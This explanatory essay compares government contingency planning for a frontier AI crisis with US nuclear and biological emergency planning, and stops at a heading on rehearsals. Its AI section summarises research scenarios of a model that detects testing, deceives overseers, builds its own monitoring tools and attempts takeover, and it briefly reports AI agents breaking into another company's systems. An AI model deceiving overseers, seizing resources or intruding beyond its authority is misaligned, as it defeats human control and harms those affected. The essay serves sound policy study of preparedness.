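# Government contingency plans for a frontier AI crisis, compared with nuclear and biological emergency planning

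## What is a contingency plan for frontier AI, and what would it have to cover?

A contingency plan specifies, before a crisis, who will do what, on whose authority and by what means if a stated event occurs. Governments have long kept such plans for nuclear attack, reactor accidents and epidemics, but whether they need them for artificial intelligence is a newer question. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that in September 2024 an international group of AI experts called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness".

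Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines it by capability in its survey *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The definition sets no fixed threshold of computing power, so the systems that count as frontier change as the technology advances.

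Training a frontier AI system produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. Most users never handle this file; they send requests to the developer's data centre and receive only the answers. A developer that hosts its model this way can watch for dangerous requests, close accounts, repair faults or switch the model off. It cannot do any of this with a copy that someone else holds. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models afterwards. A stolen copy cannot be recalled either, and the thief may be unknown. Much of what a government could do in an emergency therefore depends on where the copies are.

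### Four kinds of crisis

Researchers have mostly worried about four events: an AI system escapes control, somebody uses one to cause mass harm, somebody steals a system's weights, or a rival state makes a sudden advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through an example of each of the first three for the US federal government and sketches the fourth.

In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, a company develops a model that multiplies the pace of AI research by ten, after its previous model had already doubled or tripled it. Tests suggest that the new model can recognise when it is being tested and may soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably. The safety team asks to slow down, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful competitor might get there first. Within days or months, few people understand the experiments, and earlier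 versions of the model have built most of the tools used to monitor it. Once the model has gathered enough resources and influence, it tries to take over. Wasil and colleagues say the best time to intervene is before the runaway stage, and they give officials 48 hours from the first warning signs to halt development, secure the weights and call in AI and national-security experts.

They concede that the particular takeover they describe is unlikely, but argue that a threat need only be plausible to deserve preparation. Researchers also dispute the assumptions behind the scenario, for instance that developers may be unable to control an AI agent's goals. Plausibility is a fair standard for writing a plan, which costs little, but it does not settle how much a government should spend on the staff and equipment to carry one out.

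"Loss of control" has no agreed meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that they differ on, among other things, whether control can be recovered. The definition in the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers even a system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions. A government that tied its emergency powers to the bill's wording could end up declaring frequent emergencies over everyday faults, while one that waited for the Singapore condition might act too late. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's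 control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition is the most useful here because it excludes everyday faults but includes cases where a response could still help.

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research prefer to grade scenarios by degree rather than set a single threshold. They took twelve scenarios from a review that covered 130 works, according to Apollo Research's summary of the playbook, and rated each for severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The scenarios fell into three bands.

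- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of the economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Contingency planning is mainly about the middle band of severity, because a company can usually deal with a deviation and nobody is left to respond after an extinction. Gruetzemacher similarly reasons that if regaining control would be impossible, the only useful work is done beforehand, to make it difficult but possible. He also distinguishes accidental losses of control from adversarial ones, a difference that a single plan could easily miss. Accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, stop once somebody breaks the connection, so he recommends automatic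 circuit-breakers. An adversarial system adapts to the response, so for these he recommends a series of deliberate, authorised steps of increasing force.

People could use an AI model to cause mass harm even if it followed instructions. In an example from Wasil and colleagues, a company finds that its model can help design biological weapons, adds safeguards, and publishes the weights over the objections of some of its scientists. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards. People with little expertise can now develop dangerous pathogens and buy the materials without alerting the firms that screen orders. Because nobody can "unrelease" the weights, Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention. But officials would still have to deal with an outbreak or an attacker, and the response would pass from AI experts to disease experts.

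In the theft scenario, a company has paused work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. While the company discusses the next step with the government, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. It may lose control of them, or keep control and use them for cyber and military attacks. Before the theft, a government can lock down the data centre, warn off the suspected attacker or disrupt the attacker's operations, but afterwards it has to deal with everyone who holds a copy.

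A rival's sudden advance differs from the other scenarios because it involves no faulty product and perhaps no crime. Wasil and colleagues imagine an AI system that does five to ten years of military research in one year. They also imagine that the United States is close to building a system that could undermine nuclear deterrence, and that a rival such as China believes its position as a great power is at stake. War might then break out before the system exists. The first warning would probably be an intelligence assessment, and the government that felt threatened would have no legal power over the company concerned.

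### The six elements

A plan for any of these events needs the same six elements found in an ordinary office fire plan: a trigger, a named lead, legal authority, means to act, lines of communication, and rehearsal.

| Element | Office fire plan | Frontier AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Smoke sets off the alarm, or someone who sees flames breaks the glass | A stated event, such as a developer finding its model running on computers it does not control |
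| Named lead | The fire warden, until the fire brigade arrives | One official, identified by post, and a deputy |
| Legal authority | The warden may send everyone out; the brigade may break down doors | A law under which the official can issue an emergency order, a binding instruction to a company to restrict or stop a system at once |
| Means to act | Extinguishers, exits, hydrants | Staff with the skill and access to stop the model and secure the weights |
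| Lines of communication | The alarm, the emergency number, the roll-call outside | Working contacts at developers, data centres, other agencies and foreign governments |
| Rehearsal | The fire drill | Live drills, or tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis |

Wasil and colleagues recommend most of this, including "red-lines" that trigger a plan, clear duties for each agency, contact lists, hotlines and regular drills. They give less attention to legal authority. They want the government to halt a company's work within 48 hours, but their list of first steps includes no law under which an official could order it. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that the US president announced in October 2026, supplies a named lead only if its head is responsible for emergency decisions.

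Now suppose the office has no fire plan. It has a rule against storing petrol, a yearly wiring inspection, and a duty to notify the insurer of any fire within a day. All three are sensible, but even if people follow them exactly, nobody will know during a fire who can order the building cleared or which stairs to use. Much AI policy is like this. A law or company framework that lists the dangers a developer must guard against is a risk policy, like the petrol rule. Testing, such as that done by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that examines frontier AI systems, is like the wiring inspection. Incident reporting, a duty or promise to tell an authority that something has gone wrong, is like the call to the insurer.

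Reporting can still set a plan in motion, if one exists. Wasil and colleagues separate detection (officials receive the warning) from escalation (they recognise it and pass it upwards) and response (somebody intervenes in time). They describe a staffer who receives an alarming report about a model and does not know whom to tell, or who tells a superior who lacks the background to see the danger. In both cases, officials receive the warning but no response follows. Companies have this weakness too. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, also reviewed companies' safety frameworks and found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

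Emergency law can separate these tasks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes four phases in China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Risk policies, testing and most reporting belong to the first two. A contingency plan is prepared in the first phase so that the third will work. It need not be specific to AI, since a general disaster plan may already supply a lead, a legal power and a telephone network. It is usually less clear what would trigger the plan and whether anyone on its contact list would know how to stop a model.

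### How an outsider can tell

Governments seldom announce that they have no plan, so outsiders have to look for evidence of one. A published plan is the most direct evidence. It can show what triggers a response and who leads it, though not whether the contact details are current. Statutes establish what officials may lawfully do, but not whether they are ready to do it. Budgets show staff and money, and occasionally the existence of work whose content is secret. An exercise is good evidence that officials have thought about the problem together, but weaker evidence of a plan, because organisers may run the exercise to find out what a plan should contain.

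An official's admission to a legislature that no plan exists is stronger evidence than an assurance that everything is under control, because officials have little reason to invent the admission and the assurance is easy to give. Conduct in a real incident is the hardest evidence to fake. If everyone knows within hours who is in charge, someone probably decided that beforehand. Confusion suggests that nobody did, but it is weaker evidence because an incident can be too small to trigger an unpublished plan. That caveat applies to the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

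The World Internet Conference tried to judge readiness by scoring 24 countries on 22 indicators, using only public information available by 31 August 2026. About 40% of the countries had what it calls relatively stable arrangements for incident response, emergency coordination, recovery and review. Only six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven for cross-border notification and joint exercises. The 40% is not a count of contingency plans, because the indicator combines several tasks and a country could do well on it without a trigger or a named lead for an AI emergency. The survey also leaves out military uses of AI, and it would give a government whose arrangements were entirely classified the same score as one that had none.

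### What secrecy can hide

The US presidential emergency action documents show how large that blind spot can be. They are proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress that government lawyers draft in advance for the president to sign. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that collects records about them, traces the first to the Eisenhower administration's plans for keeping government running after a nuclear attack. Past versions authorised censorship of the news, detention of "dangerous persons" and suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Mark Medish, a former National Security Council official, called them "a set of contingency plans" in The Nation article *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy*.

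None of these documents has leaked, and the Brennan Center has found no evidence that any administration shared them with the relevant committees of Congress. Outsiders know of them through budget and archival records. In its *FY 2018 Performance Budget*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told Congress that it was reviewing "approximately 56" of the documents and that the portfolio as a whole was classified Secret. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Inventory for FOIA Request 2015-0067-F* (2018) lists 52 folders on the subject, some 6,812 pages, many of them closed to readers.

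The library released a little over 500 pages, from which the Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) pieced together the outline of several documents. At least one was designed to carry out section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war shut down or take over wire communications. The Bush administration seems to have added three more on the same subject. The Brennan Center warns that a president might stretch that power to the internet. If so, the US government may already have a draft order it could use in an AI crisis, at least one involving a hostile state, even if it has never written a plan for AI.

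The absence of a plan from the public record therefore supports the finding that no plan is public, but it is weak evidence that no plan exists. We also can't assume that a budget line would reveal a secret plan, because the known examples of secret plans don't include any that left no trace.

A lack of public information about a plan is stronger evidence that no plan exists when many people would have to know about it. A draft proclamation needs only a few lawyers and a signature, but stopping a frontier model would take the developer's engineers, the operators of its data centres and quite possibly a foreign government. If officials have never contacted any of them, the plan lacks lines of communication, however good the written document may be.

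## How do governments prepare for nuclear emergencies?

The United States has prepared for nuclear emergencies since 1946, and much of that planning is public, unlike the president's draft proclamations. Congress, presidents and regulators built the system one part at a time, usually after an accident, a threat or a dispute over who should hold the weapons. Some parts keep a nuclear weapon from going off without the president's order, and others protect the public when a reactor fails or radioactive material goes missing.

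### Custody of the weapons

The first dispute began soon after the first nuclear test, in July 1945. The armed forces wanted to regulate nuclear research, while many researchers wanted a civilian body that would let them exchange results, according to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from the weapons laboratory Sandia. The U.S. Congress chose civilian control in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could appeal the commission's decisions to the president, who made the final decision.

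The president could also direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb points out in its entry on the *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that this was a rule about custody (who physically holds the weapons). The law did not mention who could order their use.

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons did not last. A paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961, traces the decline. In August 1950 some non-nuclear bomb components went to bases in Britain. In April 1951 President Truman gave the military a small number of complete weapons to station in Guam. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes that he did not consult the commission first. President Eisenhower released more weapons to the military, and in 1956 he authorised the automatic transfer of the entire stockpile in an emergency. By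 fiscal year 1961 the commission controlled less than 10% of the stockpile. This happened because the armed forces kept asking for looser control and presidents mostly agreed, not because of any accident or scandal.

### Coded locks and the two-person rule

Nuclear weapons must always detonate on the target when the president orders it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. The two requirements can conflict. For example, keeping a bomb ready on a runway makes it more likely to detonate when ordered, but also more likely to detonate when it shouldn't.

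By 1960, some US nuclear bombs were on allied aircraft. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) describes how, late that year, a senior Los Alamos scientist advised a US soldier in West Germany that if he ever feared somebody was about to misuse the bombs on the German fighter-bombers, he should shoot at the bombs.

Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements "actually conformed to law". He and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to European allies until there were plans to fit them with locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), Kennedy ordered permissive action links for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether US or allied forces held them. These coded locks keep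 a weapon from arming until someone enters the right number.

President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had offered him five versions of the programme. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied quick-alert aircraft, and would have cost $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, which Wiesner expected to be finished in August 1964.

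Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks: to stop a lone "psychotic", to satisfy the law on US control, to prevent unauthorised use by US or allied troops in a crisis, and to make a seized weapon useless. The available locks would probably stop the lone "psychotic" and deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not guarantee that a seized weapon would be useless, because a thief with enough time might bypass the lock, so Wiesner recommended research on weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried. He added that commanders could keep the code at any level, even with the US officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, and the lock would add little control from above.

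The two-person rule guards against misuse by people with legitimate access. At least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised act. The practice came from finance, where banks had long required two keys for some vaults. Pedersen found no evidence of it in nuclear weapons work before Kennedy's 1962 memorandum. But the memorandum barely mentions the rule, so the military may have adopted it earlier.

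*Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, cited in *The President and the Bomb*, allows an exception to the two-person rule if an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. War exercises do not count as emergencies. The rule protects well against one bad actor but much less well against several. Pedersen describes the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow Airport, in which an insider identified the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination, and the robbers threatened both until they complied. The Department of Defense therefore screens people before they work with nuclear weapons and keeps checking them afterwards.

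### Lost bombs and a threat to Boston

A bomb that needs a code to arm it can still scatter plutonium if the aircraft carrying it crashes. In January 1966, a US B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, in southern Spain, and dropped four hydrogen bombs. When two of them hit the ground, their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. A third landed largely intact, and the US Navy spent about eleven weeks recovering the fourth from the Mediterranean. Two years later, another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, a US base in Greenland, where the explosives in its four bombs also scattered plutonium. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but after Thule the US Air Force stopped flying bombers on routine alert with nuclear weapons aboard.

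Engineers then put more work into making bombs fail safely. Burr notes that Sandia's film on weapons safety covers Thule in a chapter called "A Catalyst for Change". Modern US warheads contain switches called stronglinks, which block the electricity needed for detonation until they receive a particular pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. The warheads also contain weaklinks, components that are needed for detonation but fail early in a fire or crash. Weaklinks are meant to disable the weapon before the stronglinks give way.

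The Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per credible accident. Engineers cannot run enough crash tests to verify these figures, so they depend on analysis and on having anticipated the accidents that could happen. Some protections also reduce performance. An explosive less sensitive to heat and shock, for example, is heavier and bulkier, and not every warhead uses it.

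Governments had to prepare differently for theft. In 1974 somebody demanded $200,000 and threatened to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston. The US government had scientists who could detect radiation but no standing team to search a city, so it had to improvise. The threat was a hoax. Officials then set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, made up of scientists and technicians on call to find a nuclear device, identify it and help disable it. It is now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team and is part of the Department of Energy.

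### Reactors after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, reshaped reactor emergency planning. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the public response was chaotic. Two days into the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left. Local officials had evacuation plans for a five-mile radius and were drafting plans for ten and then twenty miles during the crisis.

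President Carter gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the lead in emergency planning outside nuclear plants. In 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, made detailed emergency plans a condition of operating one. The two agencies also signed an agreement in October 1980 on how to work together during an emergency, according to the federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile.

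Emergency planning starts with two zones around each nuclear plant. Within about 10 miles, people might breathe in radioactive material or receive a dose from the passing cloud, so officials prepare to evacuate them or keep them indoors. Within about 50 miles, the main danger is contaminated food and water. Governments may test supplies there and remove unsafe ones, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. State officials may also extend protective measures beyond either zone.

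Each emergency then falls into one of four classes. The table follows the NRC's *Emergency Classification*. "Federal guide levels" are the radiation doses at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises action to protect the public.

| Class | At the plant | Radiation expected off site | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | A possible decline in safety, or a security threat | None that calls for action | Plant staff get ready and follow a set procedure |
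| Alert | An actual or possible substantial decline in safety | Minimal, far below the guide levels | Emergency staff stand ready; outside authorities get current reports |
| Site area emergency | Actual or likely major failure of systems that protect the public | Below the guide levels beyond the site boundary | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff take up their posts |
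| General emergency | Substantial core damage, actual or imminent, or staff lose physical control of the plant | Above the guide levels | Planned measures to protect the public |

The plant's operator decides which class applies by comparing conditions with a list agreed in advance. It must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Louisiana's emergency office, GOHSEP, tells residents in *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels* that they don't need to do anything at the two lowest classes. At a site area emergency, officials sound sirens and give instructions if people need to protect themselves, according to the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2022). In a general emergency, the operator recommends protective measures but cannot order an evacuation. That decision belongs mainly to state and local governments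 under the current federal plan, FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023). The NRC monitors the plant and advises.

Declarations in the lower emergency classes give everyone involved practice. US plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*. Officials in a county with a reactor can expect an occasional real call about a minor problem, so a wrong telephone number is likely to be discovered before a major emergency.

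Every two years, each plant also holds a full exercise with the surrounding state and local governments. The NRC grades the operator, and FEMA grades the state and local governments. If emergency preparedness falls short and nobody fixes the problems within four months, the NRC must decide whether to shut the reactor down. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished building it in the 1980s, but the county and state refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant never went into commercial operation.

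### The federal plan and its lead agencies

FEMA's 2023 annex sets out in advance which agency leads the federal response, based on who owns or regulates the source of the danger. It replaced a 2016 version, which followed earlier plans, including one that FEMA (1996) drew up with 16 other agencies.

- **The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy** leads for weapons in its custody and for its own facilities.
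- **The NRC** leads for the reactors and materials it licenses, though FEMA may coordinate federal help outside the plant.
- **The Department of Energy** leads when somebody accidentally loses or finds radioactive material.
- **The Environmental Protection Agency or the Coast Guard** leads for most material that no federal agency owns or licenses, depending on whether it is inland or on the coast.
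- **FEMA** leads the response to a deliberate attack, while the FBI leads the criminal investigation.

Several agencies may lead in the same emergency. If thieves stole material from a licensed plant and used it in a bomb, the NRC, FEMA and the FBI could all have a claim to lead. The annex relies on them to coordinate. Officials must treat any possible terrorist incident as actual terrorism until the attorney general, acting through the FBI director, decides otherwise. This avoids delay at the start, but rescuers and investigators will be working at the same site, where FEMA gives priority to saving lives.

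The annex creates no new legal powers. Each agency acts under existing laws, which the annex lists, from the Atomic Energy Act to the Stafford Act, the general law on federal disaster aid. The publicly available annex covers the theft of a radiation source but expressly excludes nuclear war. It refers to several classified presidential directives, which suggests that a plan for nuclear war exists but is not public.

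### How the plans have held up

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of US nuclear weapons to test two theories about dangerous technologies. The first is that organisations can run them almost without failure if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. The second, the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", is that serious accidents will eventually happen when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads faster than people can step in. Perrow argued that extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated.

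Sagan found a long run of near misses in the weapons programme, even though its money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful had made it look like a good case for the optimists. Several of the near misses began with a safety measure. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a Wisconsin airfield, a wiring mistake turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

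Thule is an even better example. The bomber that crashed there had been monitoring the base's missile-warning radar so that commanders could tell whether a sudden loss of contact was caused by an attack or a technical fault. If it had hit the radar station, or if one of its bombs had exploded, it could have produced the same signals that commanders expected from a Soviet strike.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, falsely showed a large Soviet missile strike on its way. Test data that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. NORAD later built a testing site separate from the live system.

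Optimists can reasonably reply that, as far as the public record shows, no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authority, and that in each of these cases something or somebody stopped the chain of events. Sagan's evidence does undermine the habit of assuming that each safeguard simply adds protection, though I would not read it as proof that disaster is inevitable. The check that saved the situation in 1979 worked because the sensors were separate from the computer that had gone wrong.

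Japan's reactor planning faced a harder test on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down. Japan had an emergency law, a command centre near the plant, evacuation plans and yearly national drills. The earthquake knocked out the command centre's power and communications. The building also lacked filters against radioactive air, and its staff had to leave within days. On the evening of 11 March, the government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave. It extended the order to 10 and then 20 kilometres the next day, although its plans covered only about 10. Some families fled into more contaminated areas because officials had not released forecasts of where the radiation would go. Dozens of hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after the evacuation.

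A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima disaster "profoundly manmade". It faulted emergency drills for leaving out a severe accident that coincided with a natural disaster, and the prime minister's office for intervening directly at the plant and confusing the chain of command. The United States advised its citizens in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from the plant, five times the distance for which it prepares evacuations at home. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered US plants to be ready to keep reactors cool after a long loss of power, and the plants now rely partly on portable pumps and generators to do this.

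### Scoring the system

US reactor planning has all six elements. The four emergency classes serve as the trigger, and the annex names the lead agencies. State and local governments have the legal authority to move people, and the NRC can order an unsafe plant to shut down. Plants, counties and federal agencies have trained staff, a duty to notify one another, and sirens. Independent evaluators grade the rehearsals. The weakest element is the means to act in a very large accident, because FEMA expects specialised equipment and expertise to run short.

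Arrangements for lost, stolen or damaged weapons score almost as well. A missing bomb is a clear trigger, the department that had custody leads the response, and a trained search team exists. The Department of Defense also stages mock attacks to test how well it guards its weapons, though outsiders can confirm less about how these exercises go. For an apparent nuclear attack, it is clear who leads and who has authority, because only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The trigger is less reliable, as the 1979 false alarm showed, and communication also depends on the other side, through arrangements such as hotlines. Much of the rest is secret and can't be scored.

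Japan could have claimed to have most of the six elements on 10 March 2011, the day before the Fukushima accident began. Readers can therefore use the checklist to identify a government that has no plan, but not to tell whether a plan will work.

The United States took a long time to reach this point. The table counts from the first nuclear test, in 1945.

| Safeguard | Year | Years after the first weapon | What prompted it |
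|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody in law | 1946 | 1 | Dispute over military control |
| Order for coded locks | 1962 | 17 | Weapons spread among allied forces |
| Two-person rule, earliest evidence found | 1962 | 17 | Fear of a lone individual |
| End of routine nuclear-armed alert flights | 1968 | 23 | Palomares and Thule |
| Nuclear search team | 1974 | 29 | Threat to Boston |
| Reactor emergency rules | 1980 | 35 | Three Mile Island |

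The last figure overstates the delay, because the first full-scale civilian power plant in the United States opened in 1957, 23 years before the rules. Some measures were delayed even though the ideas for them already existed. The concept of the coded lock dates from 1958, four years before Kennedy's order, according to a Brookings Institution study that Pedersen cites. A federal task force proposed the 10-mile and 50-mile zones in December 1978, three months before the Three Mile Island accident, but no rule yet required them.

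## How do governments prepare for biological emergencies?

Most epidemics start in nature, though a biological emergency can also start with a laboratory accident or an attack. A new disease may spread for weeks before any doctor notices it. A nuclear emergency, by contrast, usually starts with a weapon, a nuclear plant or a radioactive source that somebody owns. Governments prepare for biological emergencies by restricting access to the most dangerous microbes and toxins, writing plans for responding to an outbreak whatever its cause, and rehearsing those plans. In 2020, Covid-19 tested the plans of nearly every country at once.

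### Controlling dangerous agents

Laboratories match their precautions to the danger of the work. The standard US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, describes four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill and requires little beyond a sink and safe working habits. Level 2 adds limits on who may enter and cabinets that draw air away from the worker. Level 3 covers agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, so air flows into the laboratory and not out. Level 4 covers often-fatal diseases that have no vaccine or treatment, and staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle the agents inside sealed cabinets. The manual is advisory, but funders and regulators can require laboratories to follow it.

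Biosafety levels are mainly meant to prevent accidents, and until the 1990s US law did little to prevent deliberate misuse. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed ten times in the early 1990s to release biological agents in central Tokyo, according to the law review article *Responding to Bioterrorism* (2005). In 1995, a US microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* says he was a former member of the white-supremacist group Aryan Nations and bought them by mail order. A court convicted him of fraud for lying about why he wanted the bacteria. Laboratories didn't have to register before sending such material to one another, or report the transfers (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023).

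Congress responded in 1996 with a law on transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins between laboratories. It required the health department to list these "select agents", register the laboratories that exchanged them and set safety rules for the transfers. A laboratory that held select agents but never sent or received them did not have to register.

In autumn 2001, anthrax sent in letters made 22 people ill and killed five of them. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, but he died before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with permission to handle the material, which is the kind of threat that the two-person rule guards against for nuclear weapons.

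Congress then extended the rules from transfers to possession. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us*, any laboratory that wants to hold one of 63 listed agents must register, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. Inspectors visit, sometimes unannounced. The laboratory must promptly report a theft, loss or release, and the programme can suspend its registration or refer the case to criminal investigators. Since 2012, the agents most open to misuse have formed a separate top tier.

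The number of registered laboratories and other organisations fell from 521 at the end of 2003 to 230 in 2024, which left fewer sites to guard. Over roughly the same period, the number of approved people, who must be checked as potential insider threats, rose from about 7,600 to 8,500. In 2021, officials refused access to 22 people.

The programme reports no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory since 2003 and no deaths among laboratory workers. Laboratories reported almost 3,600 possible releases, in which three workers fell ill, and none of them infected anyone else. This is a good record, but it is the regulator's own account and depends on laboratories noticing their mistakes. In 2015, the Pentagon disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending live anthrax for about a decade to laboratories that expected dead samples. The rules also cover only listed agents, so they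 have no effect on a new disease that jumps from animals to people.

### Plans for an outbreak

The main federal plan is FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the counterpart of the nuclear annex. It replaced the 2017 edition, which was in force when Covid-19 arrived. The health department leads the public health response, and the FBI leads any criminal investigation. If the president declares an emergency or disaster under the Stafford Act, FEMA joins the health department as a lead agency. The State Department handles relations with other countries.

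In the United States, state, local and tribal governments hold most legal powers over an outbreak, and private companies provide most health care. Federal officials can gain additional powers by declaring an emergency. The health secretary can declare a public health emergency, which makes money available and allows the department to waive certain rules. The president can declare a national emergency, which activates powers in other laws. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency under the International Health Regulations, the agreement that requires countries to report dangerous outbreaks.

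The trigger for a coordinated response to an outbreak is less precise than the four emergency classes for reactors. The health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response decides when several agencies need to work together, after considering more than a dozen factors. These include how severe the disease is, the supply of treatments and whether similar cases have appeared in distant places. Officials can't write exact thresholds for a disease that nobody has seen, but without thresholds they can more easily put off a decision.

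The annex is also unfinished. Its table of contents labels a section on allocating public health resources "Placeholder", three years after US states bid against one another for masks. Its handling instructions restrict it to people with a need to know and bar it from public websites, subject to freedom-of-information law, but anyone can download it from FEMA's website. A restricted marking may therefore not mean that a plan is secret.

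Staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote a more practical guide in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* divides an outbreak into stages, from normal operations through "elevated threat" and "credible threat" to a full response. For each stage, it lists questions, the departments that should answer them, the decisions that follow and who should make each one. The table gives three examples from the "credible threat" stage of an outbreak abroad.

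| Question | Who answers | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the foreign government sharing its data openly? | Health, State and Agriculture departments, and USAID, the foreign aid agency | Whether to watch, investigate further or offer help | White House policy committees below cabinet level |
| Can screening travellers stop the disease? | Health, Homeland Security, Labor, Transportation and State departments | Whether to screen travellers or restrict travel | Health department, cabinet-level committee and president |
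| Are vaccines or treatments available? | Health, Defense and Agriculture departments, and USAID | Whether to donate stockpiled supplies | Health department and cabinet-level committee |

The playbook listed new coronaviruses among the threats that would cause heightened concern. It recommended deciding early whether to ask Congress for more money and appointing a single federal spokesperson. But it created no legal duties and described its steps for outbreaks abroad as a "proposed guide", so a new administration was free to ignore it.

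A plan also needs supplies. Since 1999, the United States has kept medicines, vaccines and equipment in what is now the Strategic National Stockpile. The government sent out tens of millions of masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In March 2020, the health department said the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a year of a severe pandemic.

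### Three rehearsals

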